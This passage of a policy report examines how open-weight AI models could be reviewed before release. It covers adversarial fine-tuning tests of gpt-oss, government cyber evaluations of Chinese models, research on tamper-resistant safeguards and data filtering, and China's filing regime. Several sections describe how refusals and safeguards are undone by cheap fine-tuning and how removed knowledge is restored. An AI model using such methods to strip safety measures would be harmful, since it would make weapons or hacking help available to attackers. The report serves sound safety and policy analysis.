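A public reviewer could adopt the method, though Tse and colleagues would extend it beyond fine-tuning to other changes to the weights, such as merging and distillation. The reviewer would first have to choose what budget to assume for the attacker. A seven-figure budget is reasonable for a well-funded criminal group but too low for a state.

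The testing budget matters less if the testers lack skill. OpenAI's result is credible largely because its researchers attacked the model with the methods they use to build their best products. A small lab or a government agency would probably mount a weaker attack, which can make a dangerous model look safe. The developer usually knows best how to improve its own model, but it benefits if the attack fails. A reviewer could require every developer to carry out a minimum attack, then repeat part of it with the developer's tools.

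The reviewer would also need a safety margin for attack techniques developed after approval. To estimate it, the reviewer could take a previously approved model each year, attack it again with the newest methods and the original budget, and record how far its scores had risen. After a few years, it could base the margin on the average rise instead of a guess. If outsiders turned out to be able to achieve results like K3.1 Pro's, the margin would have to be large, and few capable open models would pass.

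Testing a dangerous version of a model costs much less than training it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates that one long attempt on a simulated network cost $46 with the Chinese open model GLM-5.2, so ten attempts would cost less than $500. AISI also warns that tests with small budgets can understate what a model can do, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). Arcee spent about $20 million on its open model, so training a dangerous version would have added 5 percent to its costs at $1 million and 25 percent at $5 million. Collecting the training data also requires specialists, and the 14 business days that OpenAI allowed for changes suggest that a review would take weeks at least.

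A reviewer could spare most smaller publishers this expense by letting one approval cover the thousands of derivative models that people make cheaply from the original. If the original remains harmless after a competent $5 million attack, someone who spends $10,000 adapting it has probably made nothing worse than what the reviewer has already seen.

### Why the comparison with other open models loosens the standard

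OpenAI's second question was whether gpt-oss would advance the frontier of open models in biology. OpenAI at first compared the model mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528. SecureBio found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better, by about three to five points on its automated tests. During the review, two other Chinese companies released Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2. OpenAI added them to the comparison and found that on most tests some open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. It concluded that releasing gpt-oss was unlikely to advance the state of the art significantly.

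The marginal risk fell because competitors had published stronger models, not because OpenAI had made gpt-oss safer. OpenAI reported no evidence that those competitors had tested their models in the same way. If a reviewer approves any model that adds little risk beyond what is already public, the least careful publisher sets the standard for everyone else.

The comparison also had a technical flaw that could make the added risk look larger or smaller than it was. OpenAI did not fine-tune the rival models or give them its browsing tools, so it underestimated how dangerous they could become, which made gpt-oss look worse by comparison. But the finding that other models scored at or near gpt-oss's level came from comparing unmodified versions. If gpt-oss gains more from hostile training than its rivals do, the release added more risk than that finding implies. To measure the added risk properly,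 OpenAI would have had to attack every model in the same way, which it lacked the capacity to do.

How much Moonshot's K3.1 Pro adds to what anyone can download depends on the model it is compared with. By the company's figures, it solved 47.7 percentage points more of the exploit tasks than K3, which is a large advance. But it adds nothing beyond DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7 percent on the same test.

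Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot does not want open weights to extend the absolute frontier of hacking ability. The company says its model remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Moonshot argues that staying behind lets this ability spread gradually and helps people who audit old software. But closed models keep improving, so under Moonshot's rule open models could reach any level of ability a few months later, without a closed service's safeguards.

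Wallace and colleagues acknowledge the problem of the rising baseline and advise developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk. Because gpt-oss passed both tests, nobody can tell which one OpenAI would have followed if they had disagreed. A public reviewer would have to decide this in advance. If a model must pass both, the reviewer would have to refuse any model above the fixed limit on absolute risk, even if an equivalent model is already public. If passing either is enough, the fixed limit stops mattering once any developer publishes a model above it.

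### What the American and British agencies found

Two government bodies regularly test open models: Britain's AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In 2025, NIST reported that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost and security. That November, CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model so far, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1.

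| Open model | Tester | Hacking result | Leading closed models on the same test |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | CAISI | 32% of hard capture-the-flag challenges (estimated from a sample) | 71% (GPT-5.5) |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | CAISI | 39% of the same challenges | 70.5% (GPT-5.5) |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | AISI and CAISI | 11 of 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network | 28.5 steps on average |
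| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | AISI and CAISI | 17 of 32 steps in the same attack | 28.5 steps on average |

The time gap is shorter than it might look from these scores. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well at hacking as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. For open models released between January and September 2025, the gap was six to ten months. CAISI measured general ability across several fields and put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind.

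CAISI's figure was much less flattering than DeepSeek's own, which put V4 Pro level with American models only two months old. CAISI had chosen its tests in advance and included some that the developer could not have seen. A company has reason to choose tests that make its model look strong when advertising it, but would have reason to make it look weak when seeking approval, which is a good argument for letting the reviewer pick the tests.

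Neither CAISI nor AISI tested models the way OpenAI did. CAISI states in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that it tested no version with the built-in refusals removed. AISI made no special effort to bring out the models' best performance and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Refusals hardly mattered in hacking, since GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten exploit-development tasks on which CAISI checked for them. They matter more in biology, where CAISI measured how often the model answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct, so a reviewer can't tell from that test whether the model would help someone make a weapon.

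### Would the strongest open models of 2026 pass?

The strongest open models of 2026 would probably fail under OpenAI's fixed threshold. On hacking, the 2025 decision rested heavily on the finding that gpt-oss could not complete a simulated network attack by itself. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed the 32-step attack in one of ten attempts. The simulation covers about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The two agencies concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it access. They got this result without fine-tuning the model.

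There are reasons for caution. AISI's network has no defenders, and it is not one of the five that OpenAI used. Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that K3 scored 32.2 percent on a test of developing exploits, against an average of 76.2 percent for leading American models. K3 did not gain the ability to run its own code on the target in any of the 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so in 20 on average. However, Moonshot's own test requires running code on the target, and K3.1 Pro solved 81 percent of it. Moonshot's tasks are different and the model gets a hint, but a reviewer could no longer rely on the weaknesses that cleared gpt-oss.

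A version of GLM-5.2 fine-tuned as OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss would probably reach High in biology, but the evidence is less direct, and neither agency has published such a test. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High in July 2025, and CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released five months after ChatGPT Agent. Overall ability is an imperfect guide to ability in biology, but gpt-oss passed partly because it trailed o3, and the best open models have since overtaken o3 in overall ability.

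Under the comparison with other open models, however, K3.1 Pro would pass on hacking, because DeepSeek V4.1-Flash scored higher on Moonshot's test. Smaller open models, including gpt-oss, would pass under either standard. Wallace and colleagues expected the fixed line to become harder to meet. They wrote that if AI kept improving at a similar pace, even small open models might reach High, and developers would then need new ways to keep releasing weights safely, such as stopping users from tuning a model towards particular tasks.

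## Experiments on removing dangerous knowledge during training

OpenAI could publish gpt-oss because the model was too weak to be dangerous. As AI improves, fewer models will pass a capability test for that reason. To publish a strong model, a developer would have to make it good at most things but reliably bad at a few dangerous ones. Training it to refuse isn't enough, because anyone with the weights can undo the refusals with a few steps of fine-tuning at trivial cost. Researchers have therefore tried to remove the dangerous knowledge, first from finished models and more recently during training.

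### Safeguards added to a finished model

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced TAR, a method that trains a model against simulated attackers. The team first made Llama-3-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, forget material related to weapons. Then, over 750 rounds, they fine-tuned copies of the model for 64 steps (small updates to the weights), as an attacker would, and adjusted the original so that the same attack would achieve less.

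The experiments used WMDP, a multiple-choice test of expert knowledge that is relevant to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. The undefended model scored 70.5 percent on the biology questions, where guessing would score 25 percent. Across 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long, the TAR model averaged 35.2 percent, while models with four other defences recovered to more than 60 percent. TAR also lowered the model's accuracy on unrelated subjects by 10.6 points, which is a lot for a developer trying to compete.

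The protection was weaker than it first appeared. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) repeated the tests on TAR and a similar defence, RepNoise. Both failed in some runs when the attacker tried again with a different random seed. Changing the fine-tuning software or the format of the test questions could also change the result. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) extended this work to six defences and found that they weaken as the attacker keeps training.

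### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep a model from learning dangerous biological knowledge by filtering its training data. They used a language model to collect key terms from about 24,000 documents on biological threats, and flagged any training document that contained at least two of them. A small classifier could then clear harmless documents, but for the main stage of training they skipped it and removed every flagged document, about 8.4 percent of the total. Filtering used less than 1 percent as much computation as training.

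They then trained several models from scratch, some with filtering and some without. Each had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens. On a version of the WMDP biology test that offered no answers to choose from, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers found no loss of ability on unrelated tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

The filtered models also resisted fine-tuning far better than models protected by earlier defences. O'Brien and colleagues trained them on biological-threat text for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what defences added after training had withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text had quickly undone one of those defences, but it left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged.

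Filtering did not stop a model from using information that someone gave it. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions that non-experts would find hard alone but easy with a particular paper's abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. The researchers then added circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen subject, and this stopped the models from using the abstract to answer. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

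O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model which only repeats what a search finds gives an attacker little help, because the attacker could read the source directly. That is true of a single fact but less convincing for a long technical paper that a novice couldn't follow without a tutor. Casper and colleagues point out that nobody has directly tested how a large model that lacks the knowledge but has search tools compares with a knowledgeable one on complex tasks.

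### What it would cost to put the knowledge back

In absolute terms, 10,000 steps is not much. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a sceptical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that the whole attack cost about $200 in computing. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could run several thousand more for very little money.

They put more weight on the cost of the training data. The WMDP data and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and an attacker would need text that is both really dangerous and correct. A novice could hardly judge whether it was correct, so this is a better argument than the one from computing costs. One weakness is that a single capable group could assemble the data and republish the model with the dangerous knowledge restored.

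The other weakness is that in some fields the missing data is already public. Evo 2 is a model trained on DNA sequences instead of text, and its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), other researchers restored some of the model's dual-use abilities by fine-tuning it on those genomes. Anyone can get the genomes of many known viruses from public databases, so an attacker wouldn't need experts to write the missing data.

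Any protection also weakens as computing gets cheaper. The forum post calculates how much a safeguard must cost to break today to hold off an attacker with $10,000 for three years. The answer is about $27,000 if only hardware improves, and roughly $740,000 if training methods also keep improving at their recent rate. The post acknowledges that the second figure is uncertain, but even the first is more than a hundred times $200. The $200 figure is a minimum, because nobody knows how much more fine-tuning the filtered models would have withstood.

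### Modules that a developer can delete

Filtering produces one model with a fixed set of abilities. A developer that wanted to sell a version with advanced virology knowledge to vetted laboratories and publish a version without it would have to pay for two training runs. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026), a project of the research company AE Studio with Anthropic, describes a way to get both versions from one run. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cited it in July 2026 as a possible way to make open models safer.

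The method, called GRAM, adds a small module to each layer of a model for each sensitive subject. When the training text is about virology, the virology modules always learn from it, while the rest of the model learns only some of the time. Most of the specialised knowledge therefore ends up in the modules. The developer deletes the modules before publishing the weights.

The researchers tested this on a model with 800 million weights and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, a stand-in for specialised code. Deleting a module worked about as well as never training on the subject, and the model kept nearly all its general ability. The model also resisted fine-tuning meant to restore the knowledge about as well as a filtered model did, while the same attack mostly reversed a standard unlearning method. But the attack used about 500,000 tokens,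 a tiny fraction of what O'Brien and colleagues used, and Roland and colleagues expect an attacker with more resources to recover part of the knowledge.

GRAM did better than filtering when the researchers removed the labels from half the training data, which matters because no developer can label trillions of tokens perfectly. Each model's score was the fraction of the full model's training after which the full model predicted text on the removed subjects equally well. Filtering scored 0.85, close to no removal, because the unlabelled virology went into the general training data. GRAM scored 0.60. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tested a forerunner of GRAM on Wikipedia's biology articles and also found that it did better than filtering when labels contained errors.

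A model that scores 0.60 is still far from ignorant, though part of that score probably reflects general skill with language. The score also measures how well a model predicts text, whereas a reviewer would want to know whether the model can help someone in a laboratory. Roland and colleagues call the research preliminary, say Anthropic has not used it in its production models, and don't yet know how to turn a GRAM model into one that follows instructions.

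A developer might prefer to remove dangerous knowledge from a model it has already trained. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) proposes moving that knowledge into new parts of the model and deleting those parts before release. Some of the knowledge remains in the rest of the model, so the method ends with light unlearning, a kind of step that fine-tuning has usually reversed.

### Whether the results hold for large models

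Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. Nobody has published a successful test of filtering near that size.

The trend in small models is encouraging. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents, found that filtering held back larger models more, up to 1.8 billion weights. Roland and colleagues found the same for filtering and GRAM up to 5 billion, although they ran the two largest sizes only once. Both results are relative to an unfiltered model of the same size, and the bigger filtered models still had more knowledge of the removed subject than the smaller ones. A reviewer with a fixed limit would care about the absolute level, so a developer who used the same method on larger and larger models could eventually fail the review.

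In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered the training data and also, at regular intervals during training, adjusted the model's weights to make it worse at predicting some of the removed documents. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for weapons knowledge, and measured how much medical text an attacker needed to make each model perform as well as an unfiltered one.

| Weights in the model | Filtering alone | Filtering plus suppression |
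|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.39 million tokens |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 2.09 million |

Suppression made the largest model about 20 times harder to repair than filtering did, and the advantage grew with model size. But the repair still took only 2.09 million tokens, about one ten-thousandth of what that model had trained on. Filtering alone looks far weaker here than in *Deep Ignorance*, where models resisted 300 million tokens. However, the two experiments used different tests. Glarou and Jaggi stopped when the model predicted medical text as well as an unfiltered small model, while O'Brien and colleagues asked whether it could answer expert questions. A reviewer can learn little from either number without knowing which test produced it. *TamperBench* (2026) tries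 to provide a common test, and put 21 open models through nine kinds of attack.

The closest thing to a test on a large model is gpt-oss-120b. According to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), OpenAI said it had filtered hazardous biology out of that model's training data. Casper and colleagues, citing OpenAI's study of hostile fine-tuning, count this as a case where filtering didn't work. They suspect that the details of the filter matter, but developers publish too little about what they removed to show which ones.

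### Why hacking is harder to remove than biology

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works on precise knowledge found in a small share of documents. A model can't work out most facts about a particular virus from novels and news reports, so removing specialist papers from the training data keeps the model from learning them. They suggest filtering doesn't work on general tendencies, such as rudeness or a willingness to help with crime, which a model can pick up from almost any text. Casper and colleagues add that filtering seems to work better on a whole field of science than on a narrow topic within one.

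Removing a whole field harms legitimate users, because making vaccines and making weapons require some of the same knowledge. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, suppressing medicine also made the model worse at biology, though the drop was much smaller than in medicine. A vaccine researcher might find such a model useless. That may be acceptable for an open model that most people use for coding and office work, since programmers might not notice the difference.

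Hacking knowledge is harder to separate from the rest of the training data. To exploit a flaw in a program, a model has to read code, notice where the program mishandles its input, write code that triggers the mistake, and debug it until it works. Apart from the intent, this is ordinary software work. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) pairs attackers' skills with defenders' skills, and most pairs are close to identical. It matches writing malware with writing security tools, and reconnaissance with monitoring threats. A developer can filter out hacking tutorials, but it can't filter out programming and still have a marketable model.

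Some experiments seem to contradict this. TAR lowered scores on the cybersecurity part of WMDP, and GRAM isolated cybersecurity knowledge as cleanly as virology knowledge. But WMDP is a multiple-choice test, and the GRAM module held what the model had learned from academic papers on security. Neither experiment tested whether a model could break into anything. Moonshot's experience is better evidence, since K3.1 Pro became much better than K3 at exploiting real software flaws even though the company had removed hacking material from its training. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss is consistent with this, because general incompetence held that model back, and developers are working hard to fix that.

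### What a reviewer could accept as proof

| Risk | Can a developer remove the ability? | Evidence a reviewer could accept |
|---|---|---|
| Help with biological weapons from a language model | Probably, at up to about 7 billion weights; unproven in large models | Hostile fine-tuning on expert data, with relevant documents supplied, plus a comparison with an unfiltered twin |
| Design of viruses by a DNA model | Only partly, because the missing data is public | Tests after fine-tuning on the excluded genomes |
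| Help with chemical or nuclear weapons | Small models only, in a few experiments | The same tests as for biological weapons, after more research |
| Cyberattack | Not without damaging ordinary programming | Tests showing that the finished model is too weak |

For biology, a reviewer should certify only a narrow claim. Qi and colleagues compare such a claim to the rating of a safe. A TL-15 rating means that the safe withstood an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The equivalent for a model would state the score the model stayed below, the amount and quality of the fine-tuning data, the attacker's budget and the kinds of attack tried, each repeated with several random seeds. A legislature could then decide whether that much resistance was enough, as it decides how strong a bank's safe must be.

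The quality of the attack data would matter more than the number of steps. A test with poor data would make a model look safer than it is. A government could pay experts once to write a good dataset, keep it secret and use it on every model, so that no single publisher would have to pay for it.

Training the same model with and without filtered data would show what the filter achieved. Nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have performed without filtering, because its developers trained no unfiltered version. A developer can't afford to train a frontier model twice, but it could train pairs of small models at several sizes, as Glarou and Jaggi did, and show the reviewer how the filter's effect changes with size. It would have good reason to do this early. Casper and colleagues warn that a filter's failure may show up only at the end of a long training run. A developer that then failed the review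 might have to start again, which a small company like Arcee might not be able to afford.

The reviewer would also want to know what the developer removed. Stella Biderman, one of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers, told Fortune that AI companies keep their training data secret for competitive reasons and because they worry about copyright. The simplest solution would be to let the reviewer inspect the data confidentially. Casper and colleagues also describe cryptographic "proof of training", which could let a developer show how it trained a model without publishing the data, though researchers are still developing these methods. Filter records would only be supporting evidence, since OpenAI could have produced them for gpt-oss.

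With that evidence, a reviewer could reasonably approve a small filtered model on biological risk. This weakens premise 3, that nobody can bound later gains in capability, because it gives at least a rough estimate of the effort one such gain would take. For a model the size of K3, the reviewer would have to extrapolate from models hundreds of times smaller, and a cautious reviewer would refuse approval until somebody had tried filtering at that scale.

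No comparable proof exists for cyberattacks. The reviewer could approve a model only by finding that it was still bad at hacking, and each improvement in its programming ability would make that harder to show. A developer could therefore remove everything its model knew about pathogens and still fail the review because the model was good at writing software.

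## China's registration system and its open-weight releases

Since August 2023, companies in China have had to go through a government review before offering a chatbot to the public. China is home to most of the strongest open-weight models. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, cites a Hugging Face report that Chinese models made up 41 percent of language-model downloads on the site over the past year. The mandatory review has not stopped open-weight releases because it covers services, and publishing a file of weights does not seem to count as one.

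### Which services need a filing

China's main rules are the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). They apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China, including through a programming interface (API). Providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must also carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the internet regulator.

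The draft of the Measures would have required this of every generative AI service before its public launch, according to the newsletter Pekingnology. The final wording is narrower, but ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* reports that it still generally covers all public-facing products, including ordinary chatbots and image generators. The final text also added an exclusion for companies, universities and others that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. A lab can therefore train a model of any size, and a bank can use one internally, without filing anything.

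On paper this is a filing, and the Measures do not mention approval, but it works much like approval in practice. ChinaTalk describes several rounds in which the authorities test the model directly. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* (2025) reports that a voice assistant Mercedes-Benz filed that year had passed review by several national authorities and was "approved for operation".

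According to the Cyberspace Administration of China's latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), 1,245 services had completed a filing by October 31, 2026, and local offices had registered another 955 applications that call an already filed model. The number of filed services was 302 at the end of 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*, and 748 a year later, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The notice gives no figure for failed filings, so outsiders cannot calculate a pass rate.

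It also gives no processing time. The best official figure comes from the city of Beijing, which accounts for about a fifth of all filings. In February 2026, city officials said they had cut the average processing time from four months to two by guiding companies individually, as GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) reports. Beijing has also opened four "service stations", where staff explain the rules and check applications before companies submit them, according to Qianlong's *备案259款、日均调用量超14亿次！北京亮出"AI家底* (2026).

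### What the tests look for

The technical requirements are in a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect in November 2025. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and MiniMax, which all publish open models, helped draft it. It lists 31 risks in five groups and sets a minimum number of test questions for each risk.

| Group of risks | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions |
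|---|---|---|---|
| Violating "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion, harming the national image, promoting terrorism, obscenity | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender or age | 450 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing copyright, disclosing trade secrets | 100 |
| Violating other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy, harm to health | 140 |
| Unsuitability for sensitive services | 2 | Inaccurate answers in medicine or finance | 40 |

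The question bank must contain at least 2,000 questions in total, and at least 90 percent of the sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks. The standard applies the 90 percent threshold to the model's unfiltered output, so a company has to train the model to give acceptable answers and can't rely on a filter. Providers must also prepare 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history and heroic martyrs. The second set would expose a model that avoided discussing China altogether.

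The list of 31 risks doesn't explicitly include weapons or cyberattacks. Instructions for making a nerve agent would probably count as endangering national security or other people's health, or as content that the law prohibits. But a model that gave such instructions in one of every ten sampled answers could still reach 90 percent. That tolerance may be reasonable for offensive remarks, but it is not for weapons. The test also measures only a model's answers, so a model that can explain how to make the agent but refuses to scores the same as one that can't.

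### Why publishing weights seems to need no filing

The Interim Measures mention neither weights nor open source. They define a provider as someone who uses generative AI to provide generative AI services, and weights generate nothing until someone runs them. A lab that uploads its weights to Hugging Face, an American site, therefore does not appear to be providing a service to the mainland public.

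This reading is an inference, and the regulator could reject it. Under the national standard, providers offer services through "interactive interfaces, programmable interfaces, etc.", and "etc." could cover other channels. Uploads to ModelScope, which China Policy describes as China's answer to Hugging Face, would be easier to treat as an offer to the Chinese public.

The companies' behaviour fits the narrow reading. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) dates the release of DeepSeek-V3 to December 26, 2024, and that of R1, the reasoning model built on it, to January 20, 2025. A separate review of even two months would not have fitted into those 25 days unless DeepSeek had submitted R1 long before finishing it. Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025) lists DeepSeek's service among those that had completed the filing process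 by the end of March 2025, but filing a chatbot does not give a company permission to publish the weights behind it.

Alibaba, which develops Qwen, was in the first batch of companies to win approval in 2023, according to The Decoder's *China's AI boom continues as 40 new models clear regulatory hurdles*. It published Qwen3 in April 2025 under a licence that allows almost any use. In 2026 it sold the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 only through its API. Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, thinks the reason was commercial, since Alibaba runs a large cloud business and can earn more by hosting its models. Alibaba resumed publishing its largest models with Qwen 3.8, which supports his explanation over official pressure.

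Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and released the weights on July 27 (Sharma, 2026, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*). Cheung and Wang (2026) write in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that the release came a day ahead of schedule, and they do not describe a permit for the upload. Leaders of Chinese labs reported no government pressure to close their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of that month's World AI Conference in Shanghai.

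None of this rules out private conversations between officials and companies. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government could stop any Chinese company from publishing weights, by legal or other means. He concludes that officials did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk.

The standard's rules for AI on phones and other devices give an idea of what would happen if filing extended to published weights. The provider must activate the service through official channels, check the model's output against keyword lists, keep logs, and send out security patches. A phone maker can do this because it controls the phone's software. Three phone-based services completed their filings in September and October 2026. The publisher of an open model can do none of these things. It also can't suspend users who keep entering prohibited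 requests, as the standard requires of services generally, or stop a model from producing illegal content, as the Interim Measures require. If China applied its service rules to published weights, they would be a de facto ban, even on harmless models.

The filing and registration duties fall on whoever runs a model for the public. A company that downloads Qwen and builds a Chinese chatbot on it becomes a provider and has to file or register its own service. The Hangzhou Internet Court divided responsibility in a similar way in February 2025, when it heard a copyright case against a platform whose users had generated pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. Just Security's *Open Questions for China's Open-Source AI Regulation* explains that the court held the platform liable because it had adapted an open model for particular uses and made money from the results.

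China's registration system is close to Howard's proposal that California regulate deployment rather than the release of weights. It is the only large-scale trial of his idea, although China adopted the system for reasons he would not share.

### Controlling speech and preventing catastrophes

Regulating services suits a government that worries about political content mainly when it reaches many people, because it is hard to reach an audience in China without using a service the government supervises. Webster doubts that officials fear dissidents who use open models. Running the most capable models at full capacity can take millions of dollars in hardware, and the platforms where a dissident would have to publish verify users' identities and monitor their posts.

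The authorities can therefore tolerate how easily users can remove safeguards (premise 2). Webster notes that Chinese models are published with some political discipline already in their weights, but Howard's example of Qwen 2 72B showed that a little fine-tuning can remove it. The regulator is not concerned with people abroad who do this, and anyone in China who offers the modified model to the public has to file it as a new service.

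Someone using a model to make a nerve agent or break into a hospital's network would run it privately, where a review of public services would never find them. To reduce that risk, a reviewer would have to examine the weights before publication and consider what a hostile user could modify them to do, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The Chinese filing process has no such step for weights that a company publishes without offering a public service.

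China is therefore a good counterexample to the critics' broadest claim, that a country which reviews AI before release cannot also have open models. But no Chinese developer has had to pass a review for catastrophic misuse in order to publish, so China's experience doesn't show that an open model could pass one. Kimi K3 would have been an obvious candidate for refusal under such a review, since British and American testers found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking.

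Opponents of review in the United States draw a different lesson from China's filing system. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, written for the James Madison Institute, a think tank, argues that it began as light registration and became licensing once officials started withholding approval until a model's politics satisfied them. This is a reasonable warning about how review can expand, but the expansion he describes concerned services. After three years, it had not led to a filing requirement for published weights.

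### Proposals to restrict open releases

That could change. *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (The Wire China, 2026) reports that on July 17, 2026, the day after Moonshot announced K3, Xi Jinping told the Shanghai conference to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". Some observers took this as a promise to keep Chinese models open whatever the risks. Webster disagrees, because Xi's next point was to "ensure security and controllability" and Xi ended the speech by calling for better measures against loss of control. Webster thinks the government wants both openness and control and hasn't yet decided how to balance them.

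Beijing benefits considerably from openness. Chinese models have spread into companies around the world and undercut expensive American services. Publishing weights also helps startups that lack the chips to serve many users themselves. Webster expects officials to restrict releases only when risks that they can't reduce by other means outweigh these benefits. A serious cyberattack using a Chinese model, or a demonstration that a model could help design a pathogen, might persuade them. Even then, he notes, they might require developers to filter training data instead of prohibiting publication.

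He also reports that Chinese experts have told him Beijing can be patient because the best Chinese open models are roughly six months behind the leading American ones. American companies should therefore run into any new danger first, which would give Beijing time to block its own releases. This reasoning is sensible as long as the gap lasts and American companies disclose what they find. It also applies only to models not yet released, because Beijing could not recall published weights that turned out to be dangerous.

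Some Chinese scholars want firmer rules. According to Cheung and Wang, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers at a roundtable held by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court in May 2026. Basic open-source technology would need only a filing. Frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment. Developers would in principle not publish technology that bears on national security. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants to prohibit the release of any model whose weights could help someone work out how to make components of biological or chemical weapons, or find vulnerabilities in computer systems.

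Huang's proposal is close to the capability reading of the ban, and the part about vulnerabilities would be very strict. Any model that is good at programming can find some security flaws, so applying that part literally would probably prohibit K3 and every other leading Chinese open model.

Neither proposal is law, though the Ministry of Commerce has met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) to discuss limits on the most advanced models. A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing weights changes little. The engineer said that few people have enough computing power to threaten China's security with such a model, and that the United States, which has enough, already has stronger models. This may be true of threats to the state, but smaller attacks are cheap, as the British tests of Zhipu's GLM-5.2 showed.

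The ministry's talks had produced no decision or published rule by July 2026, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. Officials had been discussing since June how to limit foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, both open and closed. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. The Trivium China Podcast, discussing a Financial Times report, says the talks also covered transferring model weights overseas.

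A limit on such transfers would cover something the Interim Measures seem not to regulate. It could do little about models that foreigners have already downloaded, so it would matter mainly for first releases. If it applied to public uploads, a developer might need a licence before putting a new model on a foreign site, and China would then have pre-release approval for weights as well as services.

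To prevent misuse, officials deciding on such a licence would need to know what a foreign user could do with the model after modifying it. They would learn very little about that from the content tests China has used since 2023.

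## The 2026 US review framework and its exemption for open models

In the summer of 2026, the United States began reviewing frontier models before release. Like China, it settled on reviewing services but not published weights, though it did so in nine weeks and without a new law. The government announced a voluntary testing programme on June 2, forced Anthropic to withdraw two models on June 12, had OpenAI limit its next release on June 26, and presented a written framework to companies on August 4. The framework reportedly exempts open models, but the White House has not published it.

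### An order that disclaims licensing

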